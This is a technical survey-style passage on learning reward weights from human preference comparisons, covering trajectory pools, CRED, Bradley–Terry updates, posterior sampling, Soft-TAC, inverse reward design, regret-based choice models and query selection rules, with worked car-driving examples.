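The simplest source of trajectories is a fixed pool recorded before the first query. Merker and colleagues built a pool of 50,000 arm movements by taking 5,000 random pairs of start and end positions and bending the path between each pair in ten random ways. Pools can be much smaller. The CARLA driving experiment of Liu, Kong and Zhang, described later, used 50 trajectories, which make 1,225 possible pairs.

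The variety of trajectories in a pool matters more than their number. Bıyık and colleagues filled their pools by choosing actions at random and found most of the resulting trajectories uninteresting. The simulated car shuffled back and forth, and a robot meant to hit a falling capsule into a basket usually missed it. They therefore built their test set only from trajectories whose sub-rewards differed by some minimum amount. They warn that if the test set has too many uninteresting trajectories, random querying can seem to match or even beat active querying. The measured benefit of active querying thus depends partly on how researchers build the test set.

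A pool with plenty of successes can also lead to the wrong reward. Bewley and Lecue collected answers from 62 people about a small car that had to reach a goal. The car always started facing right, so it reached goals on that side more often, and most of the successful trajectories drove straight ahead. The learned tree penalised leaving a narrow corridor, and the trained car sometimes didn't move towards goals elsewhere. Although nothing was wrong with the answers, the algorithm couldn't separate straight driving from success because the two went together in the pool.

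The second source is the agent's own behaviour during training. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes a loop in which each round of queries samples the agent's recent behaviour. If the agent finds a loophole in the reward, behaviour that exploits it turns up in the queries, and people can vote against it.

This works only if people are still answering queries when the loophole appears. In one of Bewley and Lecue's runs, a single participant taught a simulated spacecraft to land and answered queries only about its first 100 attempts. The learned reward favoured being close to the ground at any speed, and the spacecraft went on to crash. A second run spread about the same number of answers over more of the training. The learned reward then penalised fast descent, and the landings became softer.

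The third way to get trajectories is to generate them for each query. An algorithm can search for the pair with the highest information gain, but Katz and colleagues found that such pairs could be absurd. One pair offered a choice between a car that repeatedly hits another and a car that leaves the road and reverses. The researchers instead drew two plausible but different weight vectors from the posterior and showed the best trajectory under each, so that both options looked like deliberate driving.

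### CRED

Tung and colleagues' CRED develops this idea and also changes the environment in which the trajectories take place. For each query, it works as follows:

1. Draw many weight vectors from the posterior.
2. Keep a few that point in very different directions.
3. For each one, find the best trajectory as if those were the person's true weights. Tung and colleagues call these trajectories counterfactual.
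4. Score every pair of these trajectories by information gain and keep the best pair.
5. Change the environment and repeat steps 3 and 4. A search method called Bayesian optimisation uses the scores so far to decide which environment to try next.
6. Show the person the best pair from any environment, and update the posterior with the answer.

In the car example, suppose that ws and wc are 1 and the posterior still allows progress weights of 0.5 and 1. Step 3 produces one car that circles and one that drives to the goal, so comparing them helps distinguish the two weights. If both weights were above the tipping point of 0.72, both cars would drive to the goal and the comparison would not help. Circling might also be impossible on a map without empty tarmac, in which case the trajectories would not distinguish the two weights until step 5 added a car park.

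Tung and colleagues tested CRED on landing a spacecraft, carrying a cup over a cluttered table and delivering food through streets. CRED could vary the wind, the positions of the objects and the road surfaces. With ten simulated users per task, the learned rewards reached correlations of 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906 with the true ones. The correlation passed 0.95 within 4 queries for landing and 10 for the table, and levelled off after about 16 for deliveries. When the queries instead showed behaviour from a policy trained on the current best guess of the reward, with some random exploration, the correlation stalled at about 0.6. Removing either the counterfactual trajectories or the designed environments slowed learning or lowered the final result.

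They also ran a study with 25 people, who answered six queries per task with each method:

| Source of trajectories | Table, median correlation | Deliveries, median correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random behaviour in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Policy trained on the current best guess | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant for the table task. Participants found CRED's pairs easier to compare and less mentally demanding. The researchers had told them which preferences to act on, such as keeping the cup away from electronics, so the study shows that people can convey an assigned preference through CRED, but not that CRED learns their own preferences.

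The comparison with the random-behaviour baseline shows the value of having better trajectories to choose from. It does not test active choice against random choice, because the baseline also selected its pairs by information gain. The better trajectories take a lot of computation to produce. With five weight vectors in each of ten environments, one question would require 50 rounds of optimisation, and in the landing task each round involves training a policy.

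### Why the pool needs bad behaviour

If no trajectory in the car's pool includes a collision, the collision term cancels out of every comparison. People's answers then give no evidence about wc, however many comparisons they make, and the trained car may drive in ways that nobody had a chance to reject. An active algorithm can't help, because it can only select from trajectories in the pool.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue for deliberately collecting bad behaviour. As evidence, they compared human judgments of real robots with those of three reward models, neural networks that score how well a robot in a video follows an instruction. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs as people did when the task was picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% when it was using tools. Guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot that had to lift a lid without touching a bowl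 knocked the bowl, and all three models kept raising the reward.

Tian and colleagues blame training data made up mostly of successes, since robotics teams tend to filter out failures or never publish them. To test this, they showed one of the models examples of failure before asking it to score new videos. Written descriptions of the failures barely helped. Adding videos of them improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding step-by-step reward scores for those videos brought gains of about 10% even on the hardest tasks. The examples came from the same tasks as the test videos, so it's unclear how much they would help on new tasks.

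They also consider the objection that a model could learn to estimate its own uncertainty, which would remove the need to stage failures. They reply that if a model has been shown only good behaviour, there is no way to measure how often it wrongly approves bad behaviour. That seems right, and it applies even more plainly to a weighted sum, because when a failure is absent, its term drops out of the sum.

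This is hard to do on real robots. Merker and colleagues showed their queries in simulation because arbitrary movements of a real arm can be dangerous, and a safety filter would leave only acceptable behaviour to compare. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* needed pairs of one success and one failure from a collection of real robot recordings, but many of the tasks had far more failures than successes. The most useful failures are probably near misses, where the robot seems to be making progress but a person would still reject the result.

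## Turning people's answers into reward weights

The algorithm described so far treats every answer as correct. If the designer clicks on the wrong car once, the algorithm discards the correct weights, and no later answer can restore them. Most methods therefore use a choice model that allows for mistakes, so an answer makes some weight vectors less probable without ruling them out.

### The Bradley–Terry choice model

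In the most common choice model, a person picks the better trajectory more reliably the further apart the two returns are:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(R(A) − R(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and β is its noise parameter. At β = 0 the person guesses at random, and as β grows the person's error rate falls toward zero. With β = 1, the person has a 73% chance of choosing the option with the higher return when the returns differ by 1, and a 95% chance when they differ by 3.

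Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every weight, so answers alone can't show whether a person is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones. Most algorithms therefore fix β in advance.

*Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) adds a third answer, "about equal", for when a person can't tell two trajectories apart. The probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A))), where δ is the smallest difference in reward a person can notice. The formula for B swaps R(A) and R(B), and "about equal" gets the remaining probability. If δ is 1 and A's reward is 1.3 higher than B's, the person picks A 57% of the time, B 9% of the time and "about equal" 33% of the time. In the paper's experiments, simulated users gave fewer wrong answers when they had this option.

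### One update

The algorithm uses Bayes' rule to compute a new posterior after each answer. It multiplies the old probability of each weight vector by the probability that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If answers depend only on the weights and the current query, the same step works for every new answer, and the order of the answers doesn't affect the final posterior.

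Suppose only three weight vectors are possible for the car, all equally likely, and β is 1. The designer sees the car drive to the goal and sees it circle, then picks "drive". The gap between the two returns is 10wp − 7ws − 0.2wc.

| Weights (ws, wp, wc) | Return gap | Probability of "drive" | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 1.3 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| (1, 0.5, 1) | −2.2 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
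| (0.2, 0.5, 1) | 3.4 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

The three answer probabilities add up to 1.85, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior. Driving is the best behaviour under the first and third vectors, so the probability that the car should drive has risen from 67% to 95%. The answer leaves those two vectors almost equally likely, even though one speed weight is two and a half times the other. The difference doesn't matter for this car, because both vectors lead to the same policy.

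The result depends on β. At β = 5, the posterior would be 0.50, 0.00 and 0.50, so one click would nearly rule out the second candidate. At β = 0.1, it would be 0.34, 0.29 and 0.37, and the designer would have to answer many more queries. Learning reward weights from answers may therefore still leave the designer to set β by hand.

Suppose the designer sees the same pair again and picks "circle". The posterior becomes 0.58, 0.31 and 0.11 rather than returning to equal thirds, because a person who gives both answers is probably close to indifferent, and the two returns are closest under the first vector. With the error-free chooser, these two answers would have ruled out every vector.

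### Sampling from the posterior

Real weights vary continuously, so the algorithm can't list every vector. A grid works for three weights, but with eight sub-rewards and 20 values per weight it would need more than 25 billion points. Rescaling is the difficult step because it requires a total over all possible vectors. Samplers avoid this step and produce a collection of vectors in which more probable vectors appear more often.

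Metropolis–Hastings, which Merker and colleagues use, is a random walk through the space of weights:

1. Start at any weight vector.
2. Propose a random move to a nearby one.
3. For each of the two vectors, multiply its prior by the probability of all the answers so far. Divide the proposed vector's product by the current one's.
4. If the ratio is at least 1, move. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio.
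5. Record the current vector, even if it hasn't changed, and return to step 2.

The unknown total cancels in the ratio. In the car example, a walk at (0.5, 0.5, 1) always accepts a move to (0.2, 0.5, 1), but it accepts a move to (1, 0.5, 1) only 13% of the time (0.10 divided by 0.79). If the walk proposes each of the other two vectors equally often, in the long run it spends about 42% of its time at (0.5, 0.5, 1), 52% at (0.2, 0.5, 1) and 5% at (1, 0.5, 1). The rule in step 4 assumes that a move and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed, and the full method corrects for cases where they aren't.

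Small moves explore slowly and produce samples that closely resemble their neighbours, while large moves mostly land on improbable vectors, so the walk stays where it is. This trade-off gets worse as the number of weights grows.

The No-U-Turn Sampler uses the slope of the posterior to make long moves that still land on probable weights. It treats the weight vector as a ball rolling over a landscape in which probable weights lie in the valleys. It gives the ball a random push and follows its path in small steps, extending the path forwards or backwards and doubling its length each time. When the two ends of the path start to approach each other, the sampler stops, because going further would only retrace the path, and draws its next sample from the points along it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an older method, simulates the same motion but requires the user to choose the path length.

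The slope is easy to calculate for a weighted sum with Bradley–Terry answers. Hard limits on the weights, such as allowing only positive values, are harder to handle because a sampler that follows the slope can step past them, so the programmer usually rewrites the weights in a form that has no limits. Either sampler works when there are only a few sub-rewards. Averaging the samples gives a single estimate of the weights, and the spread of the samples shows what is still uncertain about them.

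### Fitting a single weight vector

Many systems skip the posterior and search for the one weight vector that fits the answers best. The standard measure of fit is the cross-entropy loss:

cross-entropy loss = −average of [y·log P + (1 − y)·log(1 − P)]

Here P is the modelled probability that the person prefers the first trajectory, and y is 1 if they did and 0 if they didn't. For each answer, one of the two terms is zero, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the answer the person gave. Minimising the loss finds the peak of the posterior under a flat prior. After a single answer of "drive" there is no peak, because a longer weight vector can always make that answer more probable, so the algorithm has to limit the vector's length.

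Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, propose a different target. The trajectory alignment coefficient, or TAC, measures how far a reward function ranks pairs of trajectories as a person does. It is a version of the Kendall's tau that Booth and colleagues used to compare rankings of reward functions:

TAC = (agree − disagree) / √((agree + disagree + t₁)·(agree + disagree + t₂))

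"Agree" counts the pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and "disagree" counts the pairs they rank in opposite orders. t₁ counts pairs tied only under the reward function, and t₂ counts pairs tied only for the person. The score runs from −1 to 1. If there are no ties, agreement on 17 of 20 pairs gives a score of 0.7.

TAC does not measure how well the trained policy behaves. Suppose a designer ranks driving first, parking second and circling last. No set of positive weights ranks parking above circling. With all weights at 1, the reward function orders two of the three pairs correctly, for a TAC of 0.33, but the trained car still does what the designer wants.

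TAC itself is hard to optimise because it changes in jumps as pairs switch order. Muslimani and colleagues smooth it into a loss called Soft-TAC:

Soft-TAC loss = 1 − average of [y·tanh(α·(R(first) − R(second)))]

Here y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if they preferred the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and a larger α makes the rise steeper, which brings the score closer to TAC.

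The two losses are closely related. When α is ½ and β is 1, the Soft-TAC loss for an answer is twice the probability that the choice model gives to the opposite answer. The table compares the losses at these values. "Pull" is the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly an answer changes the weights during training.

| Return of preferred trajectory minus the other | Cross-entropy loss | Cross-entropy pull | Soft-TAC loss | Soft-TAC pull |
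|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 1.3 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| −2.2 | 2.31 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.18 |
| −8 | 8.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.0007 |

In the last row, the current weights strongly contradict the answer. Cross-entropy gives this answer the strongest pull of the four, while Soft-TAC gives it almost none. Muslimani and colleagues see this as an advantage when the person slipped, or reacted to something that no sub-reward measures. An example is the designer who rejected a trip because the car hit a cyclist, when the reward had no collision term. But if the answer is right and the current weights are badly wrong, Soft-TAC could settle on poor weights that a different starting point would have avoided.

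They prove that, as α grows without limit, Soft-TAC has the same best solution with and without wrong answers. The proof assumes that some available reward function fits all the correct answers and that the person is right more often than wrong on every pair. The experiments are less decisive. With 148 answers about a simulated lunar lander, policies trained on Soft-TAC weights landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for cross-entropy, but the difference was not statistically significant. The differences on two robot tasks with neural network rewards were not significant either, and both losses led to policies far worse than those trained on the true reward. In a racing game, however, the choice of loss clearly changed how cars drove.

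A single weight vector also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. So an algorithm that chooses queries by how much they should narrow the posterior needs samples from the posterior, or at least several weight vectors that all fit the answers.

### Priors and demonstrations

The algorithm needs a prior over the weights before the first answer. The simplest is a flat prior, which makes every weight vector up to a certain length equally probable. As the car example showed, what counts as flat depends on the units of the sub-rewards.

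Demonstrations can provide a more informed starting point. The usual model treats a demonstration as a choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced, where trajectories with higher returns are more likely to be chosen. In the car example, demonstrating driving means choosing it over circling and parking. The probabilities of that choice under the three weight vectors are 0.78, 0.10 and 0.96, almost the same as for the single answer "drive". A demonstration carries much more information when the person could have produced thousands of other trajectories.

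Bıyık and colleagues measured the benefit of adding demonstrations to queries in simulated driving, lunar landing and robot-arm reaching tasks. Ten queries with one demonstration brought the weights as close to the true ones as 20 to 35 queries with no demonstration. Using three demonstrations instead of one helped with landing, helped only at the start with driving, and made results worse for the robot arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give. They also proved that, when the algorithm picks queries by information gain, collecting demonstrations before the queries provides at least as much information as collecting them afterwards.

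They then compared one demonstration and 15 queries with five demonstrations and no queries. Fifteen people trained a real robot arm both ways and judged it better at the task when the training included queries. With demonstrations alone, the arm sometimes learned to avoid the obstacle so strongly that it never reached for the goal. The study supports adding comparisons, but it doesn't test whether choosing them actively helps, because the algorithm picked all the queries.

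### The designer's own weights as evidence

A designer who has already tried to set the weights by hand has also produced evidence. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward function as an observation about what the designer wants, made in a particular training environment. They assume that

P(written weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour the written weights produce in training)

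so a designer is likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour where they were tested. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the true weights.

Suppose the car's designer wrote 1 for all three weights after watching the car drive to its goal. Any collision weight below 15 would have produced the same driving, so the 1 is poor evidence of how bad the designer thinks a crash is. Taken literally, it would mean that a crash cancels exactly a tenth of the reward for one trip's progress.

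To calculate the posterior exactly, the algorithm would have to work out the behaviour for every set of weights the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the posterior instead, either by sampling alternative weights or by treating the written reward as if the designer had given β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces.

They tested this on a small grid called Lavaland. The designer's training map had only dirt, grass and a target, but 5% of the test map was lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often walked into the lava. A second robot sampled weights from the posterior and planned for the worst case among them, so it avoided terrain whose value the training map did not determine. This worked reliably when the robot had a sub-reward for each type of terrain. It also helped when the robot had only raw measurements and no sub-reward for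 lava, but avoiding lava was much harder when a classifier had first sorted the terrain into the three known types.

Such caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the posterior to ask the designer further questions, and Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) do this in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. In their method, the designer repeatedly chooses between candidate reward functions and can see the behaviour each one produces.

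Their example is a program that buys plane tickets for a customer, Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the weights until the program picks the right ticket, a $7 nonstop flight, and never notices that she has left out overnight flights. The algorithm then offers her two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One picks an $8 daytime flight and the other a $6 overnight flight, so her choice reveals the missing preference. She wants neither flight, so tuning the weights towards the best ticket never made her compare the two.

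In simulation, as few as five answers to small, randomly drawn queries led to better behaviour in new environments than one-shot inverse reward design did. Actively chosen queries did substantially better than random ones, and their advantage grew in later rounds. This is direct evidence for choosing queries actively, though the simulated designers made mistakes exactly as the algorithm assumed.

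### Total reward or regret

So far, the choice model has assumed that people compare total rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people often compare regret instead, meaning how far each trajectory falls short of the best possible decisions. For a single step,

regret = V*(state) − Q*(state, action)

where V* is the best average return available from that state, and Q* is the best average return available after taking that action. The regret of a trajectory is the sum over its steps. Regret then replaces return in the Bradley–Terry formula, with lower regret preferred.

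The two models differ most for short clips. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away from it. Both clips total −2, so a person comparing totals would have no preference. The first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one clip ends just before a car hits a wall at speed, and the other shows a car escaping with a scrape. The first has the higher total because the clip ends before the crash is penalized.

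If both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and chance plays no part, the two models give identical probabilities. A designer can therefore avoid much of the problem by showing complete trajectories that start in the same state.

When outcomes depend on chance, even error-free answers may not show what the agent should do. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. The gamble is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 10. A person who compares total rewards without error prefers winning to the safe option, and the safe option to losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so no number of their answers reveals whether the agent should gamble. A person who compares regret judges the decision itself, so their answers change when the prize passes 10. If the person comparing totals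 made mistakes as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the frequency of those mistakes would reveal the size of the gap between totals.

The running example hides this problem by treating an average of 0.2 collisions as the total for one trip. In a real recording, the car either hits something or it doesn't, so a person may approve of a reckless trip that happened to end without a collision.

Comparing totals can also fail when nothing is random. Adding the same amount to the reward at every step doesn't change the difference between the totals of two equally long clips, but it can reverse what the agent does. If the penalty of 1 point per step becomes a bonus of 1 point, the agent will avoid the goal to keep collecting the bonus. A weighted sum has this problem only if one of its sub-rewards is the same at every step, such as a time penalty. Comparing clips of equal length provides no evidence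 about that sub-reward's weight.

Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from online workers for a simulated delivery task on a grid. Regret predicted the answers better than total reward did, and it led to policies that better matched what people wanted. This is good evidence for simple tasks without randomness, but the regret model assumes that people can recognise the best decision, which is less likely in unfamiliar tasks. The algorithm also has to estimate the best achievable return for each set of weights it considers, which takes much more computation than adding up sub-rewards. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between total reward and regret, in which the person needs to understand only how the policy under evaluation behaves, not what the best policy would do.

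If people compare regret but the algorithm assumes they compare total reward, the numbers it learns describe how good each action is relative to the best one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mismatch. People may also be unusually averse to risk. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* suggests that a choice model that leaves out risk aversion can distort the learned reward to fit their answers.

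### Changing how people answer

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's answers fit the choice model, rather than changing the model to fit people. They taught participants the rewards in the delivery task, then showed them each clip's total reward or regret when asking for comparisons. Answers shifted towards the preferences implied by whichever number participants saw, although the researchers never told them to use it. This tested how easily answers shift and is not a practical method, because a designer who could calculate those numbers would already have the reward function.

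Training people to judge by total reward or by regret is more practical, and both kinds of training changed answers as intended. However, the learned rewards improved only after training in regret. After training in total reward, they led to comparatively poor policies, even though the answers fitted the model better. Only participants trained in total reward kept judging as they had been taught when they moved on to a different task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning regret and then a new task was too tiring. Rewording the question also helped, but only in some settings. A designer who collects comparisons should therefore decide which judgment to ask for, because "which do you prefer?" leaves that choice to each person.

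### What people believe about the environment

Someone who compares trajectories carefully may still be wrong about what the actions lead to. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether such beliefs affect feedback. Their 211 participants, mostly university students, helped an elf plan a route to a cookie past a series of holes. Half saw grass and half saw ice. A text then told participants either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. The goal stayed the same, and participants never saw the elf walk, so they couldn't find out whether the text was true.

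Participants rated the risk of slipping, then gave feedback by comparing two routes, correcting a route, and placing obstacles that forced a new one. The researchers scored the feedback by how closely it matched the best routes for slippery or stable ground. The text changed people's beliefs, and their beliefs predicted their feedback. Averaged over grass and ice, the text's effect on feedback through beliefs was 0.46 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.65). The researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so replacing comparisons with corrections would probably not remove the influence of beliefs.

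An algorithm that doesn't account for people's beliefs might infer from these answers that people like long routes. Similarly, a designer who overestimates how often cars skid would choose slow trips, and the algorithm would lower the speed weight. Shaheen and colleagues didn't train any rewards, so the size of such errors is unknown. Their texts also described extreme cases, and the effect may be weaker when people watch recordings that show whether the car skids.

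### Priors and explanations for neglected sub-rewards

Merker and colleagues address both the prior and the way people answer. A person demonstrating how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but forget to keep it away from someone nearby. A prior built from those demonstrations assigns high probability to the wrong weight for that distance, and the algorithm uses its first queries to correct the error.

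The informed prior keeps the weights of irrelevant sub-rewards near zero, with a tighter spread the more often a language model labels them irrelevant in ten attempts. For sub-rewards the person demonstrated well, it keeps the weights estimated from the demonstrations. For relevant sub-rewards the person neglected, it starts flat. An earlier method detects these neglected sub-rewards from patterns in the demonstrations. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about them, so choosing queries by information gain targets them without a special rule.

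After five answers, the method's gain over standard active learning averaged 13.0% across 20 combinations of task and neglected sub-rewards. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four answers, in a task where a robot arm carried a sharp utensil and the demonstrations had neglected both its distance from a person and whether it pointed at them. When the method wrongly classed a well-demonstrated sub-reward as neglected, it discarded good information and performed worse at first.

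The second part of the method adds an explanation to each query, with the name of the neglected sub-reward and a request to focus on it. The choice model then leaves out all the other sub-rewards. In simulations with one neglected sub-reward, this improved the learned reward at first but then made it worse. The answers showed that the sub-reward mattered but not how it should trade off against the others, and its weight kept growing at their expense. This is a serious limitation because only the ratios between weights affect the policy. Someone who judges two car trips on collisions alone can show that collisions are bad, but not how much progress is worth giving up to avoid one.

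Twelve people then tried the standard and informed priors, each with and without explanations, answering ten queries for each of two tasks. The informed prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, by similar amounts, and using both improved it most. The conditions were favourable because the researchers told participants what the robot should do, gave the algorithm the correct list of neglected sub-rewards, and used demonstrations from a simulated person.

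Participants' views were more divided. They found queries with explanations easier to answer and clearer in purpose, and their reported workload fell from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But they were not significantly more likely to feel that the queries covered what mattered, and they did not significantly prefer having explanations. One participant found it easier to teach the robot when they knew what it was unsure about. Another wasn't sure how much priority to give the named sub-reward, and a third liked deciding for themselves how to balance the goals.

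In a final demonstration, a real robot arm carried a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. After ten queries with the informed prior, the arm stayed clear of both, whichever sub-reward the demonstrations had neglected. With the standard prior, it passed closer to whichever of the two the demonstrations had neglected. Random queries led to the same errors, so choosing queries actively did not visibly make up for a misleading prior in this kitchen.

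## Choosing the next comparison

A selection rule scores each candidate pair using weight vectors sampled from the posterior, and the person sees the pair with the highest score. The rules differ in how they measure the usefulness of a comparison.

Suppose that four weight vectors are equally likely and that the pool contains three queries, each showing a trajectory A and a trajectory B. The choice model gives these probabilities that the person picks A:

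| | Vector 1 | Vector 2 | Vector 3 | Vector 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Query 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Query 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The answer to query 1 helps separate vectors 1 and 2 from vectors 3 and 4. The answer to query 3 helps separate vector 4 from the rest. Query 2 could be the same recording shown twice, since the person has to guess no matter which weights they have in mind.

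### Random choice

Drawing a pair at random takes almost no computation, and a wrong prior or value of β can't distort the draw. But it selects useless pairs as often as they occur in the pool.

The three queries yield 0.53, 0 and 0.41 bits by the information measure explained below, so a random query yields 0.31 bits on average, more than half as much as the best one. If 99 of every 100 queries in the pool yielded nothing, like query 2, and the rest yielded as much as query 1, the average would fall to about 0.005 bits, and the best query would yield 100 times as much as a random one. A selection rule's reported advantage over random choice therefore depends on the pool as well as on the rule.

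### Volume removal

If people never make mistakes, each answer rules out part of the space of reward weights, and a good query is expected to rule out a large part. Sadigh and colleagues based their rule for choosing queries on this idea and proved a bound on how many rounds it needs to converge.

With a choice model that allows mistakes, the rule counts the drop in the vectors' total probability, before rescaling, as the volume removed. Write p̄ for the probability of answer A averaged over the posterior. Answer A then removes 1 − p̄ and answer B removes p̄, so

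expected volume removed = p̄·(1 − p̄) + (1 − p̄)·p̄ = 2p̄(1 − p̄)

This score is largest, at 0.5, when p̄ is 0.5. Queries 1 and 2 both score 0.5, while query 3, with a p̄ of 0.7, scores 0.42. Volume removal therefore gives query 2, which shows the same recording twice, the same score as query 1, the best in the pool, and a higher score than query 3, which would give the algorithm some information. Either answer to query 2 halves all four probabilities, which counts as removing half the volume, but rescaling then returns every vector to its previous probability.

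Bıyık and colleagues (2019) proved that a pair of identical trajectories always gets the rule's maximum score. They attribute the rule's good results in practice to imperfect optimisation, because the search usually settles on a more informative pair before it finds an identical one. Letting people answer "about equal" also stops identical pairs from getting the maximum score.

Nearly identical pairs cause the same problem. If a robot's preferred speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, volume removal may select 4.9 and 5.1 for the person to compare. A correct answer would halve the range, but nobody can see the difference.

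The flaw in volume removal comes from combining it with a noisy choice model. If people always picked the trajectory with the higher return, and no pair tied, volume removal would rank queries in the same order as information gain.

### Information gain

Information gain is the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights. For a query with two answers, it is

information gain = h(p̄) − average of h(p)

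where p is the probability of answer A under one weight vector, the average runs over the posterior, and

h(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

The function h measures the uncertainty of a two-way outcome in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin flip, 0.47 when p is 0.9 or 0.1, and 0 when the outcome is certain. In the formula, h(p̄) is the algorithm's uncertainty about what the person will answer, and the average of h(p) is the uncertainty that would remain if the algorithm knew the person's weights. A good query is therefore one that the person can answer easily but the algorithm can't yet predict.

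| | h(p̄) | Average of h(p) | Information gain | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Query 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Query 3 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The subtraction is what exposes query 2. The algorithm can't predict the answer, but neither could someone who knew the person's weights exactly.

Computing information gain takes about as much work as computing volume removal. With the 500,000 candidate pairs and 100 sampled weight vectors that Bıyık and colleagues used in simulation, choosing each question requires computing 50 million answer probabilities. Bıyık points out that an algorithm has to solve a new optimisation problem for every query and can't solve these problems in parallel, because each depends on the previous answer. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) introduces a method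 that reduces the waiting by selecting several queries at once, which matters more for neural network rewards.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules using 100 simulated users on four tasks: a simple mathematical system, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching with a robot arm. They measured the cosine similarity between the learned and true weight vectors, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Choosing queries by information gain led to faster learning on all four tasks, whether or not users could answer "about equal". The simulated users also made fewer mistakes on these queries, especially early on.

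They then tested both rules on people, 15 for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch robot. Each participant answered 15 queries from each rule in a shuffled order, without knowing which rule had produced which. Participants rated the information gain queries as significantly easier in all three tasks. In driving and tossing, volume removal produced significantly more pairs that participants couldn't tell apart, and they preferred the final behaviour learned through information gain. This is good evidence that information gain beats volume removal, but neither the simulated learning curves nor the user study included random queries.

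The 2019 paper also gave a proof that choosing the best single query each time gathers nearly as much information as the best possible sequence of queries. But Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, note that information gain has no known guarantee of this kind. Such proofs require queries to have diminishing returns, and the usual selection rules don't satisfy the version of that condition that applies when each query depends on earlier answers.

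A more practical weakness is that information gain includes knowledge about the weights even when it can't affect the car's behaviour. Suppose two weight vectors are equally likely. Both have a progress weight of 0.5 and a collision weight of 1, but the speed weight is 0.2 in one and 0.5 in the other. Driving to the goal is the best behaviour under both. The query "drive" or "circle" still provides 0.06 bits, because a person with the lower speed weight would choose "drive" more reliably. The algorithm would therefore choose this query over one that provides 0.05 bits but might change the policy.

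### Maximum regret

*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) scores a query by regret, which here means how much the person could lose if the algorithm settled on the wrong reward weights. This is unrelated to whether people judge trajectories by regret when they answer.

The rule takes two weight vectors, w₁ and w₂, and finds the best trajectory under each. It then calculates the loss from using each trajectory when the other vector is the true one. Written with differences in return, as Ellis and colleagues present it, the score is

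P(w₁)·P(w₂)·[R₁(best for w₁) − R₁(best for w₂) + R₂(best for w₂) − R₂(best for w₁)]

where P is the posterior probability and R₁ and R₂ are the returns under w₁ and w₂. Wilde and colleagues use ratios instead of differences, but the idea is the same. The person sees the two best trajectories for the highest-scoring pair of vectors.

We can add a third candidate to the car example, with a speed weight of 1, and make all three equally likely. Circling is best under the third candidate.

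| Speed weights compared | Loss if the lower is true | Loss if the higher is true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 5.6 |

The product of the two probabilities is 1/9 for every pair, so the largest score is 5.6/9, or 0.62. The person therefore sees the car driving and the car circling. If they pick "drive", the largest score falls to 0.16. The rule never selects a comparison to distinguish 0.2 from 0.5, because confusing them loses no reward.

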